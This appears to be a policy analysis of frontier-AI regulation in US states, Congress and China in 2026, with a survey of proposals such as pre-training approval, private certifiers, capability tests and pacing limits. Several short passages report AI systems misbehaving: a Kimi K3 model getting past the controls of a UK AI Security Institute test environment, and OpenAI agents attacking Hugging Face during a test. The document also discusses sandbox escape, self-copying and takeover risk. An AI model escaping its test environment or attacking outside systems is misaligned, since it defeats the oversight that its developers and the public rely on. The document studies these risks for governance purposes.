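Political pressure has done more than litigation to weaken or block state AI laws. Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill with the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53. It passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "an unfixable bill" in a letter to the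 Senate's Republican leader, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia still won the Republican primary in June against a sitting state senator, with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

Trump's June 2026 order invites companies to give the government access to powerful new models for testing 30 days before release. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days. If testing delayed a release by the full period, 30 days would use up about a sixth of a six-month lead over China, and 90 days about half. The loss would be smaller if work on the next model continued during testing. Thirty days is also a short time to discover what a new model can do. Because the programme is voluntary, a company may decline to take part, or may release its model despite a worrying result.

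The government's main experience with such testing is at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute under Biden, and in August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their models before release. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Its staff can test for dangers that companies may not fully understand, such as a model's ability to help with weapons whose details are secret. No state agency has comparable access to classified knowledge. But the Center cannot stop a release or compel a company to hand over a model.

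On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is legally unenforceable. It goes further than the Illinois law in asking for auditors immediately and nationwide, but a company that breaks it risks only its reputation, not the fines possible under the Illinois law.

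State law could give some of these voluntary promises legal force. If a company wrote the accord or the federal testing programme into its published framework, California could fine it for failing to comply. A materially false claim about its management of catastrophic risk would also break the law, unless the claim was reasonable and made in good faith. A company can avoid the duty to follow its framework by keeping the framework vague.

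### Three states as a national regulator

State laws can work as national rules if companies find it easier to follow them everywhere, as frontier developers mostly would. A developer trains one model for the whole country, and a framework that it publishes for Californians is available to everyone. Moving its headquarters to Texas would not exempt it, because the New York and Illinois laws cover models that operate in those states. To avoid the state laws, it would have to give up customers in states that together have about a fifth of the American population. These are close to the conditions under which, according to Vogel and Bradford, strict rules can spread without an agreement.

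The law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls the three laws "an emerging de facto national standard" for transparency, but *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* calls New York's law "another unique state standard" because of differences such as its 72-hour deadline. A company can still satisfy all three states by meeting the strictest version of each duty, which means reporting incidents within 72 hours, protecting whistleblowers as California requires, and hiring an auditor as Illinois requires.

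Industry's complaint about a patchwork of state laws is stronger for AI in general than for frontier safety. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites a count by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) of 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. CCIA also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that it expects from faster adoption of AI, based on its own assumptions. The estimate is almost no help in judging the cost of three similar laws that apply only to a few very large companies.

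*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the association's head, Matt Schruers, cited online age checks and differing definitions of AI products as examples of conflicting rules at a debate in December. Both can cause problems for companies, but neither shows a conflict between the frontier laws. California and Illinois have also limited the patchwork by barring their cities and counties from writing separate frontier rules.

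Each state law also lets a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that the state has judged at least as strict as its own. New York would still require a copy of each report. Illinois would accept federal compliance in place of compliance with its whole Act, but only if the federal rule also required independent audits. Congress could therefore give companies a single reporting system without overriding the state laws, if the states judged its standard strict enough.

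States still cannot do some things well, because they have no classified information about weapons, little influence over the armed forces and no power to make a treaty with China. Even Fiefia, who wants states to keep their authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

### Congress and pre-emption

Federal law can displace (pre-empt) state law, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Congress has considered several versions of pre-emption for AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a milder proposal, a draft called the Great American AI Act. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state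 laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes it as a plan to write existing federal programmes into law and override state laws for three years. The pre-emption would apply to laws on AI development, according to *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (GovTech, 2026).

Both safety advocates and state lawmakers objected to the draft. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". In a letter of 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use such a preemption clause to get state laws struck down in court. Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". A freeze that began in early 2027 would last until early 2030, so Illinois could not start its audits on time.

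On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a more limited bill, the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models above the same 10^26 threshold. It would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. All three state laws centre on risk transparency and incident reporting, and Illinois's adds audits. The bill's list does not include whistleblower protection, and states could still protect children and regulate those who deploy or use AI.

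Trahan has since changed her approach. Under an outline she released on 19 November, the federal law would set a minimum standard, overriding weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in force. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, add that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. She had not published the full text by the end of November.

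Whether a federal law sets a ceiling or a floor for state rules matters more than whether there is a federal law at all. Under a ceiling, the national rule would be only as strict as Congress could agree to make it, and states could not respond to new dangers. This might be a good exchange if the federal duties were stronger than those of Illinois and had larger fines, since one strong rule is easier to enforce than three weak ones. If the federal duties were weaker, pre-emption would remove the only binding rules that frontier developers now face. A floor avoids that danger, but someone must decide whether a state law is "more protective". For example, it would be hard to rank a law with faster reporting and no audits against one with audits and slower reporting. Companies would also lose the uniformity that makes a national law attractive to them.

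Companies have not opposed all regulation. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026, according to Reuters. Schruers says that pre-emption is not a goal in itself and that the industry wants a harmonised national approach. Such statements are compatible with either a strict federal law or a light one that overrides state rules, so they are little guide to which law the companies would accept.

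The midterm elections of November 2026 made a weak federal ceiling much less likely. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety. Democrats also gained full control of six more state governments, and Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress.

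After the elections, Democrats still lack the votes to pass a strong federal law on their own. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans even if they all voted together. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need a two-thirds majority in both chambers, which means 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republicans in the House. An accident or a further warning from the companies could persuade enough Republicans. Otherwise, state laws will probably remain the main binding rules for American frontier developers through 2027, as New York's takes effect and Illinois prepares for its first audits.

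## What Chinese rules now require of AI developers

China requires companies to test a generative AI model before offering it to the public, mainly to check whether it produces content the government forbids. Companies can skip these tests for models they use only internally. The tests do not measure whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into computer systems. As of December 2026, the Chinese documents that address such dangers are mostly guidance or drafts.

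### The binding rules since 2022

The main enforcer is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which began by regulating online content. Its first AI rules took effect in March 2022 and covered recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which news, videos and products each user sees. The Communist Party feared that personalised feeds would displace officially approved top stories (Singer and Sheehan, *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, 2025).

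Companies had to let users switch off personalised recommendations. If an algorithm could sway public opinion or mobilise people, the company also had to assess its safety and register it with the CAC. Some duties, such as the one to "actively transmit positive energy", were too vague to enforce. The register proved more useful, and the CAC later adapted it for generative AI.

Rules on "deep synthesis", China's term for deepfakes and similar media, followed in January 2023 and required labels on synthetic content. They also extended registration to companies that only supply the technology, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey of Chinese AI rules by lawyers at the firm Han Kun.

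The Interim Measures of July 2023 brought chatbots and other generative AI services into this system. The CAC's first draft, published that April, would have required all training data and outputs to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. Scholars proposed changes, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final version was less strict. Seven agencies signed it, and the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, signed second, after the CAC. Singer and Sheehan treat the order of signatures as a measure of influence, and they read the commission's position as a sign that the government was giving economic growth more priority relative to control.

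Since September 2025, companies must also mark AI-generated content with a visible notice and a hidden tag in the file's metadata.

These are all agency rules, which rank below the laws that China's legislature passes. One of those laws, the Cybersecurity Law, has addressed AI since an amendment took effect in January 2026. The amendment commits the state to support AI research and to strengthen ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision, but sets no test that a frontier developer must pass.

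The newest rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, cover AI companions and other services that imitate a person and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. Customer-service bots are exempt. Providers must carry out safety assessments, take measures against addiction and give extra protection to children and the elderly, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Five agencies issued the rules, but the CAC has the central role in enforcing them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services*.

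### How a model reaches the public

The detailed tests come from the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025 and builds on a technical document from February 2024. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the full text. Some of the companies that take the tests, including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax, helped draft the standard.

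The "T" in the standard's name means it is recommended, whereas the labelling standard is compulsory, as Tech Jacks Solutions notes. In practice, a company that wants approval has little choice but to follow the recommended standard, because it exists to support registration and testing.

Before a developer collects training text from a website or another source, it must check a random sample, and it may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". After collection, it checks another sample and then filters everything that remains.

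Next, the developer must write at least 2,000 test questions that could provoke the model into a forbidden answer, and update them every month. It must also write at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer cover subjects including China's political system, history and national heroes, so a model cannot pass by refusing to talk about China.

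| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
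| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The developer then applies to the CAC, where specialised teams carry out their own audits, focusing strongly on politically sensitive questions. According to Singer and Sheehan, companies registered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024.

After release, the company must also monitor what users type, suspend those who repeatedly enter forbidden content, and have a procedure for reassessing the model after an important update.

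### What the tests leave out

The standard lists 31 risks that an acceptable answer must avoid. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, harming the national image or promoting terrorism. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial wrongs such as revealing trade secrets, and seven are harms to other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two concern wrong or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

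The standard's list of 31 risks does not mention AI systems that help with weapons or cyberattacks, or that escape human control. An examiner might count instructions for making a nerve agent as a danger to national security, but the standard does not require any questions about them.

The pass marks are also better suited to censorship than to catastrophic risk. Singer and Sheehan suggest that regulators may have come to see chatbots as less threatening than social media, because a chatbot's mistake reaches one person, while a forbidden post can reach millions. On that view, a 10% failure rate may be tolerable. But one good answer about how to make a pathogen could be enough to cause a catastrophe, even if it reaches only one person.

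A model can pass both tests while failing every question it is asked about promoting terrorism or extremism. A developer may write as few as 50 such questions among its 2,000 risky ones, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25. A model that failed all 25 but got everything else right would score 97.5%, well above the pass mark. The refusal test may contain as few as 20 such questions out of 500, or about 12 in a sample of 300. A model that answered those 12 when it should have refused, but refused all the others, would pass with 96%.

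Even a perfect score gives limited protection if the developer publishes the model's weights.

The largest gap in the rules is that they cover only services offered to the public, which is how the standard defines a generative AI service. A Chinese developer would not have to test an internal model like Mythos under these rules, however good it was at hacking. California's law is less demanding in most respects, but it does require large developers to summarise the risks of internal use.

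Some of the standard covers security. Developers must look for hidden backdoors in their models, watch for malicious inputs, and separate the computers that train a model from those that run it for customers. More importantly, the CAC already knows which companies offer models to the public, has staff who test those models, and, unlike the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, can keep a model off the market.

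Beijing could therefore add tests for dangerous capabilities faster than a government that had to create such a system first. It would still need different expertise. To find out whether an AI agent can break into a network, examiners have to let it try for hours in a simulated one, which is much harder than grading its answers. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the controls of a testing environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, an ability that questions about socialist values would not have revealed.

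### Law, guidance and drafts on frontier risks

Chinese officials have begun to talk about such abilities. President Xi mentioned the risk of "loss of control" in July 2026, according to Chan. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that get out of sandboxes (isolated test environments) and attack real systems. But the documents on these dangers differ greatly in legal force:

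| Document or measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Guidance |
| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | Guidance, with binding rules planned for high-risk sectors |
| National standard for the safety of AI agents | In drafting, to be mandatory |
| Measures on ethics review of AI, April 2026 | In force on a trial basis |
| Registration of AI technology exports | In force since 16 October 2026 |
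| Bans and licences for AI technology exports | Draft |

The Framework, whose second version appeared in September 2025, comes closest to Western discussions of catastrophic AI risk. It recognises that advanced AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. It does not penalise developers that ignore these possibilities.

Three agencies issued the policy on agents on 8 May 2026, after a scare over OpenClaw, an open-source agent that many Chinese users had installed. A Chinese government database recorded 111 vulnerabilities associated with OpenClaw in two weeks of April. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes the policy as rules that require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Xinhua, the state news agency, calls the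 policy "guidelines" in *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks*. That term is probably more accurate, because the document mostly announces what regulators intend to do.

The policy would impose mandatory standards, registration and product recalls on AI agents in high-risk sectors such as healthcare and public safety, while letting low-risk sectors regulate themselves, according to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*. It also aims for 70% adoption of agents across major industries by 2027 and names 19 uses for officials to promote. Regulators therefore have to make agents safe while helping to spread them through the economy in less than two years.

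The planned standard for agents could matter more than the policy because it would be compulsory. Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, says it would be the first of its kind in the world. How much it reduces catastrophic risk will depend on whether it covers agents that developers use in their own research, because a system that speeds up AI development would probably appear there first.

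The ethics measures might eventually apply before there is any product to register, since a review can take place that early. Ten agencies issued the measures on 2 April 2026, and 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) write in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that they turn abstract principles into procedures that officials can check. One principle is that AI should remain controllable, which a review board may interpret loosely if its company is under pressure to catch up with rivals.

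### The draft controls on exporting models

A proposal to control technology exports comes closer than any other Chinese official text to keeping the most capable models closed. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries published a list of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, whose export they want to ban or allow only under licence. The comment period ended on 15 November, and the list was still a proposal in early December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

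One part took effect immediately, requiring companies to register any export of the 40 technologies in advance until the final list comes into force. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), exports include selling the technology abroad, licensing model weights to a foreign user, and passing control of the technology to a foreign owner. It is less clear whether a company must register before publishing its weights online. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) suggests may refer to open-source releases.

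Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export the weights, source code or design of a large model that met any one of three conditions:

- training took at least 10^26 calculations, the same threshold as in California's SB 53
- the model has at least two trillion parameters
- the model ranks in the world's top ten on a mainstream measure, such as performance or number of uses

By ChinaTalk's count, no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth of that compute. Four models, including Kimi K3, had passed the second threshold, which is based on parameters. More Chinese models pass this one because many of them save compute by using only a small part of their parameters for each task. Developers could stay under the parameter threshold by building slightly smaller models. The third condition is harder to avoid, but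 it is vague because the ministries have not named the rankings that count.

According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, draft Chinese export rules would ban the export of AI that is highly successful at writing and running malicious code, escaping sandboxes or copying itself. The ban would also cover models trained on "core data", the state's most sensitive category. Other AI tools that find weaknesses in software would need an export licence.

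The controls would not end open release. They would not cover technology that is already public, which gives companies a reason to publish new models before the list becomes final. Foreign customers could keep using Chinese models through an online programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The commerce ministry has proposed "automatic" licences for open-source releases. If officials grant these to everyone who applies, the controls will only add paperwork and create a record of who published what, but if officials can delay or refuse them, Beijing will have a way to stop a dangerous model before its weights spread. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes that the ministries have not released all the details.

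The draft is still a change from the 2023 measures because it singles out models by what they can do. But its purpose is to protect Chinese technology and state security, and it applies only when something leaves the country. A company could train a model that writes malicious code, use it inside China and still comply with the draft.

### Why China has no single AI law

Chinese regulators prefer a separate rule for each new product or problem. They publish a draft, collect objections, issue "interim" or "trial" measures, and leave the details to technical standards that they can revise. The measures on generative AI took three months from draft to final text, and those on humanlike AI took less than four.

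China has considered a broader law. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) reports that drafts had circulated since 2023. Singer and Sheehan link the delay in passing one to a turn towards growth after ChatGPT showed that Chinese companies had fallen behind. The economy had grown by only 3.1% in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan summed up the new priority in the title of an article, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". A comprehensive law would have made developers' duties harder to relax when the government wanted room to do so.

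This method works well for harms that come with a recognisable product, such as AI companions, which regulators wrote rules for once they became popular. It works less well for a general capability, such as skill at hacking, which may appear first in a model with no product attached. Narrow rules also tend to come after the harm, as the criminal law on gene-edited embryos did.

Rules that agencies can tighten quickly are also easy to loosen. Singer and Sheehan find that Beijing asserted control over technology companies when it felt strong, between 2020 and 2022, and eased off when it felt behind. Since the success of DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025, China has had confident AI companies and a weak economy, so the pattern no longer clearly predicts what Beijing will do. A few turning points since 2017 are weak evidence for a cycle, but they suggest that the strictness of Chinese rules depends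 on the economy and the AI race as well as on how dangerous AI has become. An American government that relied on parallel regulation would have to expect Chinese rules to change for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Who enforces the rules, and how well

The CAC answers to the Communist Party's leadership, and China has no independent regulator that could enforce a rule against the leadership's wishes. Regulators tend to enforce rules in campaigns, which are severe while they last but don't address other violations. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the generative AI standard, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

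When the leadership does care, it can do far more than any American state. In its campaign against technology companies from 2020, it blocked the financial company Ant Group's public share sale at the last minute and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices, 2,800 times the maximum fine for a violation of California's SB 53. Officials also act without published rules. After DeepSeek's success, provincial authorities reportedly screened its potential investors, and some employees reportedly gave up their passports. These steps protected secrets, but there is no sign that they made DeepSeek's models safer.

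Local governments are another weak point, because their officials gain from growth and from having a famous company in their city, and so have reasons to shield it. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local industry. This changed only after Beijing sent its own inspectors. Beijing can supervise AI developers more easily than thousands of factories, because only a few developers are near the frontier. But the data centres and chip suppliers that a limit on training would have to cover are more scattered.

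China's civil nuclear industry shows that a regulator can be effective without being independent. The agencies that oversee the industry belong to ministries under Party control, but by most accounts they have regulated it well, through technical competence, openness and outside scrutiny. Chinese leaders also had a strong interest in good regulation, since a reactor accident would kill Chinese citizens and discredit the state. They might see rogue AI the same way if they became convinced it was possible.

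However, a reactor stays in one place for decades and its main dangers are well known, while an AI developer may release several models a year with abilities that nobody predicted. The International Atomic Energy Agency also provides part of the outside scrutiny by inspecting Chinese nuclear sites under an international agreement. Its inspectors look for material diverted to weapons rather than faults in reactors, but they give other countries information that does not depend on China's word. Under parallel regulation, foreign governments would have no comparable way to inspect a Chinese AI laboratory unless Beijing allowed it.

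## What further national rules have been proposed

Neither American nor Chinese rules require a company to get permission before it trains a dangerous model. Most proposals for stronger national rules would add a check at some point between planning a model and letting the public use it. The proposals differ in when the check happens, who carries it out and what makes companies comply.

### Approval before training

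*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that governments act before a model exists. A company planning a training run above 10^26 calculations, the threshold that the American state laws also use, would have to tell its government in advance. Later, it would also have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, similar to those written by operators of nuclear power plants. Eventually, a regulator could refuse permission, as regulators already can for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

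Governments would also need to know that nobody was training a large model in secret. Auditors of the largest data centres would receive regular, anonymised reports on how heavily the chips were being used. One technique is to send mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use without seeing what it is computing.

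Independent evaluators would test the model during and after training. The regulator could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training before allowing the model's release. Companies would also have to protect their model weights from theft. When Belfield wrote, no company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels. That level would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees but not the most capable states.

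To enforce these rules, a government would let only compliant companies buy advanced chips in large numbers. Losing that access is a much stronger threat than the fines in the state laws, because no company can stay at the frontier for long without new chips.

The scheme assumes that a model's capability will continue to depend mainly on compute, and Belfield accepts that the case for it would otherwise be much weaker. The assumption already looks doubtful in China, whose best models stay fairly close to the American ones in capability despite using far less compute. If China had copied Belfield's rules, they would have covered none of the models its companies had released by October 2026. Belfield also expects governments to raise the threshold over time, which would make the problem worse.

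Belfield proposes national rules, but he hopes an international agency would later harmonise them. Governments would want to know that others were not undercutting them, and companies would rather satisfy one standard than a dozen. The agency would write common standards, monitor data centres and help countries share the benefits of AI, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear power. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and it extended them over decades. Rules on AI have begun to converge without such an agency. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that American state laws and international approaches both centre on published safety frameworks.

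At a later stage, only countries with certified rules could import advanced chips. This might attract China, but the United States would have to offer chips that it now withholds to protect its lead.

### Private certifiers and protection from lawsuits

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) doubts that a government agency could do this work well. Agencies are slow to adopt new technology, and Congress underfunds even popular ones, such as the office that enforces chip export controls. A single regulator would also attract lobbying from lawyers, doctors, teachers and others whose work AI threatens.

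Under Ball's proposal, a government commission would instead license several private certifiers. Each certifier would write its own safety and security standards and conduct yearly audits of the developers that chose it. Certification would cover whole companies rather than single models, because developers now alter their models almost every week, and rules based on training compute did not cover some early reasoning models.

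In return, people could not sue a certified developer over harm that others do with its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If a criminal used a certified company's model to empty bank accounts, for example, the victims could sue the criminal but, without such misconduct, not the company. Ball compares this to the telephone network, since victims of a phone swindle cannot sue the phone company. The protection would not apply if a model escaped from the company's own systems and stole the money itself. Certification would be voluntary.

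Ball considers the objection that certifiers would compete for customers by being lenient. He answers that the commission could revoke the licence of any certifier it found negligent, and every company that relied on that certifier would lose its protection. A careful company would therefore avoid a lax certifier, because another customer's accident could expose it to lawsuits.

This works only if the threat is large and believable. If a lax certifier saved a company $100 million a year and had a 2% chance each year of losing its licence, the company would prefer a stricter one only if losing protection would cost it more than $5 billion. If most of the industry used the same certifier, the commission might also hesitate to remove protection from all those companies at once. And it would probably discover the negligence only after an accident, which would be too late to prevent a catastrophe.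 Ball suggests that lawmakers could limit the protection to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage. Companies could then still be sued over the worst disasters.

Ball sees no path to global governance of AI for now. He wants the United States to build domestic rules that other countries could easily copy, and he thinks private certifiers can work across borders more readily than governments. That may be true among allies, but Beijing is unlikely to let an American certifier into its leading laboratories. Protection from lawsuits is also worth little in China, where AI companies don't fear being sued.

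The FRONTIER Act, as Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July 2026, would also use licensed verifiers, but would make them compulsory for the largest companies. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), this requirement would apply to developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Their verifiers could see unredacted records at any time and would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Auditors of smaller developers would check only whether those developers followed their own frameworks, as the Foundation for American Innovation explains.

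The bill relies on fines of up to $1 million per violation per day instead of protection from lawsuits. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the industry. These reports would help expose lenient verifiers, but developers would still choose which verifier to hire. Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his proposal, welcomed the bill.

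### Tests for particular dangers

*How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes judging models by what they can do. A neutral technical body would set standards for the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Authorised auditors would test each model before release and certify those that passed. In June, Amodei called for similar compulsory tests that would also cover the automation of AI research, according to *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026).

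MacCarthy's tests would also apply to Chinese open-weight models. The United States can regulate the American platforms that distribute these models, although it cannot order a company in Beijing to take a test. Cloud providers and websites such as GitHub and Hugging Face would have to check that a foreign open-weight model had a certificate before hosting it. Auditors could download the weights, so they would not need the developer's help. They would have to test the model both with and without its safeguards.

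Part of MacCarthy's aim is to keep trade open. He fears that each country will ban the other's models on security grounds, although American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese ones. He cites an analyst's report that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that offers developers many different models. With certificates, Americans could keep using the Chinese models that are safe. He hopes China would adopt similar tests or rely on the American ones.

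Criminals could evade the rule by downloading an uncertified model from a Chinese website or getting a copy from someone else. Platforms could recognise exact copies of a banned file, but an altered version would look like a new model. The rule would keep dangerous models away from law-abiding companies more reliably than from criminals. Cloud providers could do somewhat better than platforms, because the largest models need expensive hardware that many users have to rent. A model with two trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at one byte per parameter, far more than a home computer can hold in memory.

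Compulsory tests also achieve little if a company can ignore the result. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a plan under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. If the Center missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway, so a staff shortage would weaken the rule without any change in the law. A bill from September 2025 would give testing to the Energy Department, which also maintains the American nuclear stockpile. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) describes a programme that would include classified tests.

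### Evaluators and rules inside the laboratory

Tests before release come too late if a model causes harm while its developer is still training it or using it internally. Amodei wants governments to require outside evaluators inside every frontier company. These evaluators would examine training methods as well as finished models, report incidents, and check that the company kept its safety promises. He points to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

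Evaluators with this access could notice problems that a yearly audit would miss, but they need to know what to look for. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Leicht says the industry has yet to agree on a standard for pacing, and Singer warns that the science of verification is still young. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that it is becoming harder to understand why models behave as they do (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

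Some bills would let the government intervene in developers' internal use of their models. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day. Developers would also have to report the theft of weights or the loss of control of a model even if nobody was hurt, which the state laws do not require.

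The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the same month, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the department could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying the order. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. It would probably not have applied to the attack, which began during a test of an unreleased model.

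A regulator also needs to know how quickly AI is taking over the work of building AI. A bill from the Office of Rep. Whitesides would have federal evaluators track how much AI systems, rather than people, train and improve new models at the laboratories that work with the evaluators.

### Legal limits on the pace of development

The most detailed plan for slowing American developers by law is *How to pace the US frontier*, a tentative proposal by the research group AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. The plan's simplest option is a temporary pause, during which companies could use their compute only to run existing models for customers.

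A less drastic rule would reserve 70% of each company's compute for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Companies might pass off other research as safety research, and an auditor would struggle to tell the difference. AI Futures Project would therefore require companies to publish the results of the safety work and most of its code. A company that used this compute to improve its models would then have to share what it learned with its rivals. But researchers might avoid testing safety methods on the company's best systems, for fear of revealing how those systems work.

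Another option would let companies use AI in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow the process in which each model helps to build the next. It would have little effect on the pace of development unless AI were rapidly improving itself, so people who doubt that AI can do this have less reason to object.

AI Futures Project prefers to limit the danger directly. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover, and the law might require it to stay below 1% a month. The group admits that this is enormously high. American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours. If three companies each ran an independent 1% risk every month, the chance of at least one causing a takeover would be about 42% over 18 months and 60% over 30 months. The monthly limit would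 therefore have to fall as development slowed, or the extra time would add to the danger. Assessors would also need a reliable way to estimate such risks, and the METR report that AI Futures Project cites as an existing example contains no numerical estimates.

The group believes Washington could impose limits almost immediately, though some might need approval from Congress. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project website replies that no existing law mentions compute allocation, frontier training runs or caps on capability, so any limit based on current law would be open to challenge. A new law would be legally safer but harder to pass. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes some support in both parties for measures as strong as a ban on superintelligence, but expects divided government to make the outcome uncertain.

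The AI Futures Project estimates that pacing AI development in the United States alone could gain a year at most, whereas an international agreement could gain years or even decades. It still favours starting in the United States, because China might follow and American officials would learn how to run such a system. The United States could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it.

### How the measures compare

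The table below compares the main proposals. The last column concerns a foreign government that has no right to enter the company or its data centres. The answers are rough judgements, because no government has fully tried most of these measures.

| Measure | Main risk | Can one country enforce it alone? | Does it lose force if the other abstains? | Can outsiders check compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
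| Approval before training | Companies building models too dangerous to control | Yes, for training on its soil | Largely, because the other country can build such models | Poorly, because a data centre's exterior does not reveal what it trains |
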